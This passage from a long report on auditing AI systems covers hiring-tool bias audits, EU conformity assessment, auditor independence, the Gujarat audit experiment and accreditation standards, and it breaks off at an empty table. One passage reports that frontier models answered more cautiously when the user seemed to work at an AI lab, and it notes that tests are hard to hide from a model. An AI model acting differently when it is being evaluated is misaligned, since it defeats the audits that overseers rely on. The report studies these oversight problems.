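Even when calculated perfectly, the required ratios don't measure whether a tool's decisions are good. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group, but it would reject excellent nurses as often as poor ones. If the software misreads the layout of some CVs and rejects those applicants, the ratios won't reveal the error as long as it affects all groups equally. One objection in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* was that an auditor cannot judge bias without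 considering whether the scores are valid, meaning whether they measure what the employer thinks they measure. The required ratios also leave out age and disability.

An auditor may go beyond the minimum, but Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer that wants the cheapest compliant audit has little reason to pay for more than the required ratios.

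### Why a missing audit proves so little

Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) tried to find out how many employers were obeying the law. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, along with large internship providers and employers from an earlier pilot. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students searched for evidence of compliance as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking through its website and its pages on two job sites, but did not submit applications. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

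| | Employers | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study cannot support that. When an employer has posted nothing, Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations:

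- it uses no automated tool;
- it uses one but has never heard of the law;
- it has decided that its tool is outside the law;
- it is still looking for an auditor, or waiting for one to finish;
- it has an audit and has chosen not to publish it;
- it sends notices by email or post;
- it has put the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are breaches and some are lawful, but in every case an outsider sees only that there is no audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether it is complying. The compliance rate is also unknown, because it depends on how many employers used a covered tool. Fourteen audits would mean 70% compliance if only 20 of the 267 employers with city jobs used one, but 7% if 200 did.

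The employers' replies are consistent with either explanation. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. That might count as a success for the law, although nobody knows whether the human recruiters who took over were fairer.

Some evidence suggests that employers withheld bad results. In the reports the study found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began searching. This does not prove that the published audits are skewed toward good results, but employers have an obvious reason to withhold bad ones. A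 posted ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to bring a discrimination claim, while the city's penalty for not posting is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of audits and found many more with low ratios, but they too could study only audits that companies had chosen to publish.

Wright and colleagues recommend basing the law's scope on what a tool does, so that any software that scores or ranks job applicants would need an audit, however little weight the employer claims to give it. They also favour a common public repository for the audit reports. Applicants would no longer have to search for each report, but the repository would still lack reports from employers that wrongly thought themselves exempt. The State Comptroller has since criticised the city's enforcement, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law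 signals increased risk for employers* (2026) treats that criticism as a warning to companies.

### The EU's conformity assessment

Most uses on the high-risk list in the EU's AI Act do not need an outside audit. All high-risk systems within the Act's main rules need a conformity assessment before sale, but for hiring software the provider (the Act's word for the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) does the assessment itself. In the wording reproduced by SpringLex (2024), the procedure for such systems "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body".

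Who does the assessment depends on the kind of system, as *EU AI Act conformity assessment* sets out:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice, critical infrastructure | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, where the provider has applied harmonised standards | The provider alone, if it wishes |
| Biometrics, where it has not applied them or none exist | A notified body |
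| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | The provider or a notified body, depending on the rules for that product |

The law presumes that providers comply if they follow a harmonised standard, which is a type of European technical standard. Whether a face-recognition system needs an outside check therefore depends less on how dangerous it is than on whether such a standard exists and the provider has followed it. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority carries out any outside check instead of a notified body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*.

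The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It confirms that, among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. It also clarifies that if a product's safety rules let the manufacturer assess it alone by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option after adding a high-risk AI component. The manufacturer must then also follow standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. Machinery has moved out of the Act's main regime, and the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law.

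The assessment covers far more than New York's. A provider must show that it has managed the system's risks, used suitable data, kept technical documentation and logs, given customers proper instructions, and made human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. To assess its own CV-screening software, the vendor would check its quality management system against the Act, compare the technical documentation with each of these requirements, and confirm that its engineers developed the product as the documentation describes. It would then sign a declaration of conformity.

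A notified body examines the same matters more independently. It reads the documentation, can obtain the training and test data, and runs its own tests if it finds the provider's unsatisfactory. It can also refuse to issue a certificate. There are still too few notified bodies for this work, which is one reason a rule requiring them to assess every hiring tool would be hard to apply soon.

The EU assessment covers bias, since the provider must look for biases in its data that could lead to discrimination. The Act sets no formula for this and no maximum gap between groups. It does give providers better tools than New York auditors have in one respect, because it lets them process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias when other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. The amendment extends this permission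 to companies that deploy high-risk systems but doesn't require them to use it.

The same software could therefore get different results in New York and the EU. The lottery described above would get an excellent impact ratio in New York, but it should fail any honest EU assessment because its choices would have nothing to do with the job. A careless provider in the EU might approve software that ranked people accurately on average but rejected far more Black applicants. In New York, an outside auditor would calculate that gap and the employer would have to publish it. The EU's criteria are better, but rejected applicants get no independent report on whether the software meets them.

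None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The EU had planned to apply most of them from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU attributes the delay to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

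Some systems will be exempt for longer, because a vendor that has lawfully put a type and model of system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without an assessment until it makes a significant change to the design. A CV-screening product launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Most vendors update their software too often to rely on this exemption forever, but they will have a reason to describe each update as minor.

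### Two bills that would go further

California's AB 1018 and the federal Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require outside audits, as New York does, but would cover a range of decisions closer to the EU's.

| | Local Law 144 | AB 1018, 2025 draft | AI Civil Rights Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Hiring and promotion | Important decisions about people, including jobs, housing and credit | Jobs, credit, housing and similar matters |
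| Who needs the auditor | Employer | Deployer | Developer and deployer, if they judge harm plausible |
| Timing | Before use, then every year | Deployers' duties begin in January 2027 | Before deployment, with impact assessments every year afterwards |

AB 1018 would require developers to evaluate how well their systems perform and give the results to their customers, and it would require deployers to submit the systems to outside audits. It would cover landlords and lenders as well as employers. A city cannot easily regulate this broadly. New York, for example, regulates employers within its borders, but many of their vendors are elsewhere.

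The federal bill's audit is more demanding because the auditor would also look for a less harmful method, which can't be found from an impact ratio alone. Suppose the vendor's software gives women a ratio of 0.6, largely because it marks down applicants with gaps in employment. An auditor might find that without this input the ratio rises to 0.85 and the software predicts job performance just as well. Local Law 144 would let the auditor report the 0.6 without looking for such a change.

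The federal bill shares the main weakness of New York's law, which is that companies decide for themselves whether they need an auditor. But the FTC would receive each developer's finding of no plausible harm, so it could ask why one vendor of hiring software saw no danger when all its competitors did. In New York, an employer that decides it is exempt leaves no such finding for regulators to question.

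It is hard to choose when to audit a system. An audit before deployment can prevent harm, but the auditor has to rely on tests because no real applicants have used the system yet. An annual audit can use real results, but by then the software may have rejected thousands of people. Software can also change between audits. New York doesn't require an audit summary to identify the version of the tool, and Gerchick and colleagues could not always tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits. They recommend that future laws require a version number.

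Neither bill had become law by the summer of 2026. On 1 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) noted that several bills had proposed independent audits of AI but that California had not enacted such a requirement. The legislature's two-year session ended on 31 August, and any bill that had not passed both houses by then lapsed. The AI Civil Rights Act, which had not advanced since its introduction, will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

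## Who chooses and pays the auditor

New York City, Illinois and the two federal bills all let the company under audit choose and pay its auditor, and all describe that auditor as independent. An auditor who owns no shares in the company, takes no bribes and writes nothing false can still have good reasons to be lenient.

### Five ways to depend on a client

In the earlier example, the frontier developer promised monthly safety tests and missed two months. The Illinois auditor must decide whether this is a "material" deviation, and reasonable auditors could disagree.

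Financial ties are the most familiar influence on that decision. A firm that earns $300,000 from auditing a developer and $3 million from advising it on security could lose far more than the audit fee if the two fall out. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a firm that tests safety controls it helped to design, so criticizing them would mean criticizing its own work. The problem is real, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter entry rules.

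A developer's choice of auditor can distort the result even if no auditor has a motive to be lenient. Suppose a developer missed two months of testing, and one of three honest firms would consider that gap material while the other two wouldn't. The developer asks each firm how it treats gaps in testing, then hires one of the more lenient two. The public gets a clean report from a firm the developer chose for its opinion.

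When audits are annual, auditors have another motive to be lenient, because each report affects who gets next year's contract. An auditor might accept an explanation that deserved another week of interviews, or mention missed tests only as an area for improvement.

An auditor who grows close to the safety staff over months of working alongside them comes to believe they are careful, and so assumes that a missing record is an honest mistake.

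The last kind of dependence is technical. Auditors increasingly use AI models to read documents and test systems, and a model from the same family as the one under audit may have the same blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from statistics to show how much this matters. If each model misses a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

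probability that both miss it = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two models each miss 10% of faults, both miss 1% of faults when their errors are unrelated, 5.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1, in which case the second model adds nothing. Adding more models of the same kind helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand of them provide no more information than two independent ones.

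### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that an auditor's incentives change its reports comes from a two-year field experiment on factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to be audited every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator.

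Audit teams needed recertification every two years, the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

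The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks.
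- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants in the ordinary system, which allowed a comparison between the two groups.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
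| Readings for airborne particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Readings for airborne particles just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means 75% to 100% of the legal limit. Auditors in the ordinary system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while 59% exceeded it in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed rules. Better auditors joining the reformed system therefore can't explain the difference. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. But in Gujarat, at least, most of the false reporting disappeared when the incentives changed.

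The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mainly because of cleaner water. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Those plants faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

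The experiment tested the four reforms only together, so it cannot show which of them produced the effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomise that change. The reforms probably depend on one another. A central pool is of little use if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without auditing more accurately. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

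### A smokestack and a language model

A bias audit of hiring software is fairly similar to a pollution reading, because a second auditor can repeat the calculation. A city could assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy on employers and repeat the calculations in a fifth of the audits. This would expose auditors who used the wrong comparison group or invented test scores.

Parts of a frontier audit work the same way. For example, a second auditor can look for records that the company ran the biology test it promised in March. But whether its safeguards are adequate is largely a judgement, and two competent, unbiased assessors can disagree widely about the risk of a catastrophe. Paying assessors to agree with the back-check on such questions would reward them for guessing the checker's opinion.

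Two honest auditors could get different results from the same model, because its answers may depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes work by the non-profit lab Transluce, which gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the apparent user. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Gujarat had a milder version of this problem, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day. Surprise visits dealt with that, but hiding a test from a model is much harder.

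Random back-checks also deter an auditor less when it has fewer clients. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each audit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a team that falsifies all 15 has a 96% chance of facing at least one, while an auditor with a single frontier client has a 20% chance. To deter that auditor equally, a public body would have to back-check almost every frontier audit, which may be feasible because there are so few developers.

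### What accountants learned from Enron

Companies have been paying their own financial auditors for much longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. These fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to protect its reputation. The Houston partners who handled the account depended on it far more. Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the next year a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had long stopped auditing public companies.

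Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that registers the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and had a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, hire the auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of audit firms, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt it. A company's audit must rotate among lead partners, but the company can keep the same firm indefinitely and still pays it.

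In 2024, PCAOB inspectors judged that auditors had signed their opinions without enough evidence in about 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the 2024 figure was about 20%. These rates overstate the problem in the average audit because inspectors often choose risky ones. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, financial auditing has detailed standards, professional exams and more than twenty years of public inspection. AI auditors have none of these yet, so their early work is unlikely to be better, and without an inspector nobody would know how often it was deficient.

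*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This non-profit would need final government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems and could be overseen by such a body.

### The rules in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

| | Who hires the auditor | Main rule on independence |
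|---|---|---|
| Illinois compliance audit | The developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | The developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment | The developer, from among licensed IVOs | The IVO must show independence from the AI industry |

The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly forbids the developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages them.

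These rules cover shareholdings and bonuses for favourable reports, but not most other influences on an auditor. A developer can still replace a critical auditor the following year. The act doesn't limit how many consecutive audits an auditor can do, or require a waiting period before an auditor takes a job with the developer. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract counts. Unlike New York City's hiring law, the act doesn't expressly exclude an auditor who helped to create what is being audited, such as a consultant who helped to write the developer's safety framework. Its general requirement to follow accepted auditing standards might still exclude that consultant.

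The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives goes further for IVOs. It would require them to report their sources of funding and revenue and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a material change compromised its independence. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report on IVOs' independence every year.

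But the developer still chooses the IVO. Few companies would be large enough to need one, so an IVO might get most of its income from three or four developers. An IVO with so few clients is unlikely to be independent of the industry. The Under Secretary's regulations could help by capping the share of revenue an IVO gets from one client, or by making it difficult for a developer to dismiss an IVO after a bad report.

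Voluntary commitments are looser still. In an accord the White House released on 29 September 2026, large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define independence or include rules for handling conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different assessments.

### Grading independence

Laws usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander would instead grade each audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor's AI tools share with the agent, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade would be the audit's overall grade.

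On the first scale, a company's review of itself scores 0, a review by a second team under the same management scores 1, and a review by an outside firm that the company pays scores 2. A review scores 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable rights of access.

Under this scheme, an Illinois auditor of a frontier developer would get 2 for control. If it relied on ordinary records that the developer could edit, it would get about 1 for evidence, and so 1 overall, because the overall grade is the lowest one. Paying the auditor from a public fund would raise its control grade to 3 but leave the overall grade unchanged. This is a reason not to rely on payment reform alone. It also fits the Gujarat package, which changed the auditors' pay and produced evidence that the plants did not control. But taking the lowest grade hides real improvements.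 Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see, but that figure depends on values they assumed.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels by how much confidence they deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. The paper recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes the top two as not yet feasible, so any frontier audit today involves some trust in the company.

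### Other ways to choose and pay

Random assignment is the most direct remedy for shopping around, but it works less well when few firms are qualified. If there are three and one already advises the developer, only two remain in the draw. An auditor also needs time to understand a frontier developer, and a new draw every year would waste much of what it had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work. A public body could assign an auditor for three years and forbid the developer to dismiss it. The auditor would have no renewal to compete for, because the next draw would also be random.

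With pooled funding, the auditor's income no longer depends on pleasing the client. Someone then has to set the fee, which was easier for Gujarat's hundreds of broadly similar plants than it would be for a few frontier developers with very different models and security arrangements. If the fee is too low, the auditor will cut corners, as auditors did under Gujarat's ordinary system. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. They also want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

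Compulsory rotation of auditors has the weakest support. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same plant when they were falsely passing 29% of readings. A new auditor also wants the plant's business and a reputation among other plants for being easy to work with. Rotation might still reduce personal closeness between auditor and client, but it does little to reduce the auditor's financial incentive to please the client while the client chooses the auditor.

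If the state did the audits, companies would no longer choose or pay their auditors. But Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because state inspections seemed to have failed. Officials may also hope for jobs at the companies they examine, or work for a minister who wants those companies to succeed. The evidence looks stronger for a smaller role, in which the state assigns private auditors, pays them from a levy, and rechecks the factual parts of their reports. This is close to what worked in Gujarat, though nobody has tried it on an AI company.

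### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. He wanted the industry to improve its models more slowly, and the evaluators would verify that companies were doing so. According to Krywko, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

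The main objection is that the evaluators would gradually become colleagues of the people they evaluate. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, imagines evaluators getting a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks, until they are almost friends with the people they are supposed to criticise.

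Chiodo and Edwards also distrust the terms of publication, which would let Anthropic redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Amodei's partial answer is that the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. That rule helps only if someone other than Anthropic can check the redactions, since an embarrassing finding about weak security is also security-sensitive.

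Evaluators who have come to trust the staff may see nothing worth publishing, so the right to publish does not resolve the concern about friendship. The argument for embedding evaluators is that it gives them daily contact with employees. Chiodo himself says that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. Daily contact helps an evaluator learn that a test was skipped, but it also makes it tempting to excuse the omission.

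Companies could reduce the risk without giving up the evaluators' access. An outside body could employ the evaluators, move them to another developer after a year or two, and bar them from joining either company for some time afterwards. A second team that had never met the company's staff could review the evaluators' conclusions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists embedding as one of several models under discussion and warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". An embedded evaluator who has come to like the company would be an example, because the evaluator's approval would carry weight with outsiders who couldn't know about the friendship.

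## What auditors must know, which standards they follow and what they may see

An independent evaluator can still approve a useless safety test if they don't know enough biology to see its flaws. Even an expert will struggle to judge a test if there is no agreed standard for a good one, or if the company shares only the results.

### The skills each audit needs

Calculating New York's impact ratio takes little more than a spreadsheet. The broader audit in the U.S. Senate bill requires several kinds of experts, and a frontier audit requires a different set.

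| Kind of knowledge | CV-screening vendor | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Statistics for small groups and missing data | Tests that bring out abilities a model doesn't readily show |
| Subject matter | Occupational psychology, recruitment | Biological weapons, cyberattacks |
| Law | Discrimination and privacy law | Frontier laws and the company's own framework |
| Organisation | How recruiters really use the scores | Who can delay a release, and whether anyone ever has |
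| Security | Protection of applicants' data | Protection of model weights |

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is based on interviews with 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write standards or train auditors. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditing requires technical skill and knowledge of law, policy and risk management. They doubted that one person could have deep expertise in all of these areas and preferred teams of specialists. Those specialists must be able to understand one another. For example, a lawyer must explain disparate impact well enough for a data scientist to choose the right calculation.

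Even years of experience testing one kind of AI, such as chatbots, may not prepare an auditor to test another, such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role, because it cannot audit a role that it lacks itself. His argument has some merit. A security expert who reads the weak developer's biology test sees twenty questions with harmless answers, but a biologist might notice that none of the questions concerns the hardest step in making the pathogen.

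Requiring auditors to match the expertise of a company's staff demands too much as a general rule. An auditor checking whether a company ran its March test needs the logs and some persistence, but doesn't need to know how to train a model. Financial auditors don't need to match the expertise of a bank's traders either. They bring in a valuation specialist when the accounts depend on a difficult valuation. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed said that the skills required depend on the claims under examination and the evidence for them, which seems a better guide than the expertise of the company's staff.

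An audit team that mirrors the vendor's can also end up missing the same expertise. If the CV-screening vendor employs nobody who understands discrimination law, the audit team won't include such an expert either, and the vendor's lack of one may be the most important thing to report.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, cover the roles by interviewing people instead of matching them. Their prototype sets out who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, with questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the communities affected. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts about the prototype. The early results were encouraging, but Kim and colleagues don't claim to show that a better process causes better outcomes.

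A weaker version of Chiodo's rule still holds: for each role that matters to the conclusion, someone on the team should be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors for this while remaining responsible for the whole report, though there may not be enough such specialists.

### Proposals for accreditation

The Illinois act requires "demonstrated competence" but does not specify how an auditor demonstrates it. An accreditation scheme would help define the phrase. Groves and colleagues distinguish accreditation, which recognises a firm, from certification, which recognises a person's skills.

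Brundage and colleagues propose a programme for frontier auditors with several tiers and endorsements for specialties. A firm might be endorsed in information security but not in biology, and a developer could see from the register that it needed a second firm. *Going pro?* recommends a similar programme for individuals, with separate tracks for different kinds of work. One interviewee suggested different levels for newcomers and experienced auditors.

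Several organisations, including BABL AI and ForHumanity, already train auditors, but the interviewees disagreed about who should run an official scheme. Many thought their own organisation was best placed to do it. They generally agreed that a government or national accreditation body should back the scheme, because otherwise whoever sold the training could also decide who was qualified.

Experienced auditors may not bother with a certificate because clients already know them, so having one could become a sign of inexperience. Clients also can't easily tell a demanding qualification from one that only looks impressive, and a course on testing this year's models may be out of date in two years. More dangerously, someone with a general AI certificate might approve a medical or financial system without knowing the hazards of that field.

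Narrow endorsements that expire would deal with some of these problems. They would also make discipline easier, because an accreditation body could withdraw an auditor's right to do biology assessments without ending its security work. But the body has to show that the auditor broke a rule to withdraw an endorsement fairly, and AI auditing has few rules.

### What accountants mean by auditing standards

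In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are rules for how auditors work. They require an auditor to have proper training, stay independent, plan the work, gather enough evidence to support an opinion, and report that opinion in a set form. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes these rules for audits of private companies, while the PCAOB, the board Congress created after Enron, sets the standards for audits of public companies.

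To judge whether the accounts are correct, auditors use generally accepted accounting principles rather than these rules. The principles settle questions such as when a company may count a sale as revenue. An audit opinion means something because the auditor followed these rules when checking the accounts against those principles.

The Illinois act adopts half of this arrangement by requiring auditors to follow accepted auditing standards. An AI auditor can plan carefully and collect evidence as an accountant would, but the accountants' rules don't cover how many questions a biology test should contain or how skilled the testers should be.

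They don't explain what makes a missed safety test "material" either. In accounting, an error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, and many auditors begin with a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit. AI auditors have no such starting point. If the developer that missed two monthly tests disputed the finding in court, each side could probably find an expert to support its view of what is generally accepted.

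AI auditors could immediately adopt one rule from accounting. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues cite this practice and argue that when an AI company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. If a company kept an Illinois auditor from seeing its test logs, the auditor could then report that it was unable to confirm compliance, instead of relying on the company's assurances.

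Standards written for frontier AI are only beginning to appear. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as the first set of standards for frontier evaluations. Its rules include a requirement to disclose conflicts of interest and a ban on payment that depends on the result. These rules help readers trust the evaluator, but they don't specify how safe a model must be.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out plans to work with AI companies to develop good practice that could later inform technical standards. The institute isn't trying to impose requirements. It acknowledges that AI's capabilities have outpaced several of the practices that companies use to manage risk, so any guidance written now may need frequent revision.

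### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages AI. The company must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose suitable controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside body can then certify that this management system meets the standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes no particular test, so both the CV-screening vendor and the frontier developer could use it. But it also sets no minimum impact ratio and no limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the criteria by "doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". The developer with the twenty-question biology test might well earn a certificate, because it has a documented process, a responsible vice-president and a signed form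 for every model.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including some on what their auditors must know. This makes it less likely that a firm with no knowledge of AI will issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. But the standard applies only to that kind of certification. A firm could meet it and still be unable to test a model's virology capabilities or judge whether a hiring tool's scores predict job performance.

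Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed welcomed imperfect standards as a start, while others feared that such standards would reduce auditing to a symbolic exercise. That fear is more persuasive when customers mistake a certificate for a judgment of the product. *Going pro?* cites a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market.

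### Twenty-eight ways to audit a system

Standards bodies also lack a method that researchers agree on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews work on audits of whole AI systems, which examine how the parts work together. It takes the idea from aviation, where such audits are routine. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, partly because of failures in how control software, review procedures and pilot training fitted together.

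CV-screening software can fail in the same way. One component extracts text from the CV, another scores it, and a recruiter sees the ranking. If the first component drops the right-hand column of a two-column CV, the second may correctly score the remaining text as showing no relevant experience. An audit of the scoring model alone would miss the extraction error.

Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Among those:

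- 65.5% proposed or conceptualised an audit instead of applying an existing method;
- the proposals took more than 28 different approaches, and the audits aimed to assess 33 different qualities, such as fairness and robustness;
- over half did not specify who the auditor was supposed to be;
- fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification;
- nearly 75% used an internal approach, often because outsiders could not get the data or the model.

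These figures cover only part of AI auditing, because the researchers looked only for audits of whole systems, searched mostly academic databases, and finished searching in November 2024. A commercial auditor may have a consistent method that never appeared in a journal. Still, a legislator who wanted to copy a proven method would have found very little in this literature. Some papers didn't examine what they claimed to. One, presented as an audit of systems for diagnosing skin cancer, measured only the accuracy of the models inside them.

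The review found the largest gap where one company builds on another's model. Suppose the CV-screening vendor uses the frontier developer's model to score applicants. The developer updates the model in March, and some applicants' scores fall. The vendor's auditor can see the drop in scores but can't examine the model, and the developer's auditor, who can, isn't looking at hiring. Davis and colleagues found that the two kinds of company rarely worked together to trace such problems end to end.

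### What an auditor sees at each assurance level

The confidence an audit deserves depends heavily on what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues rank frontier audits on this basis, using four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). A level describes how good the auditor's grounds are, whether or not the conclusion is favourable, so an auditor could report with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

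| Level | What the auditor sees | What a good result supports | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
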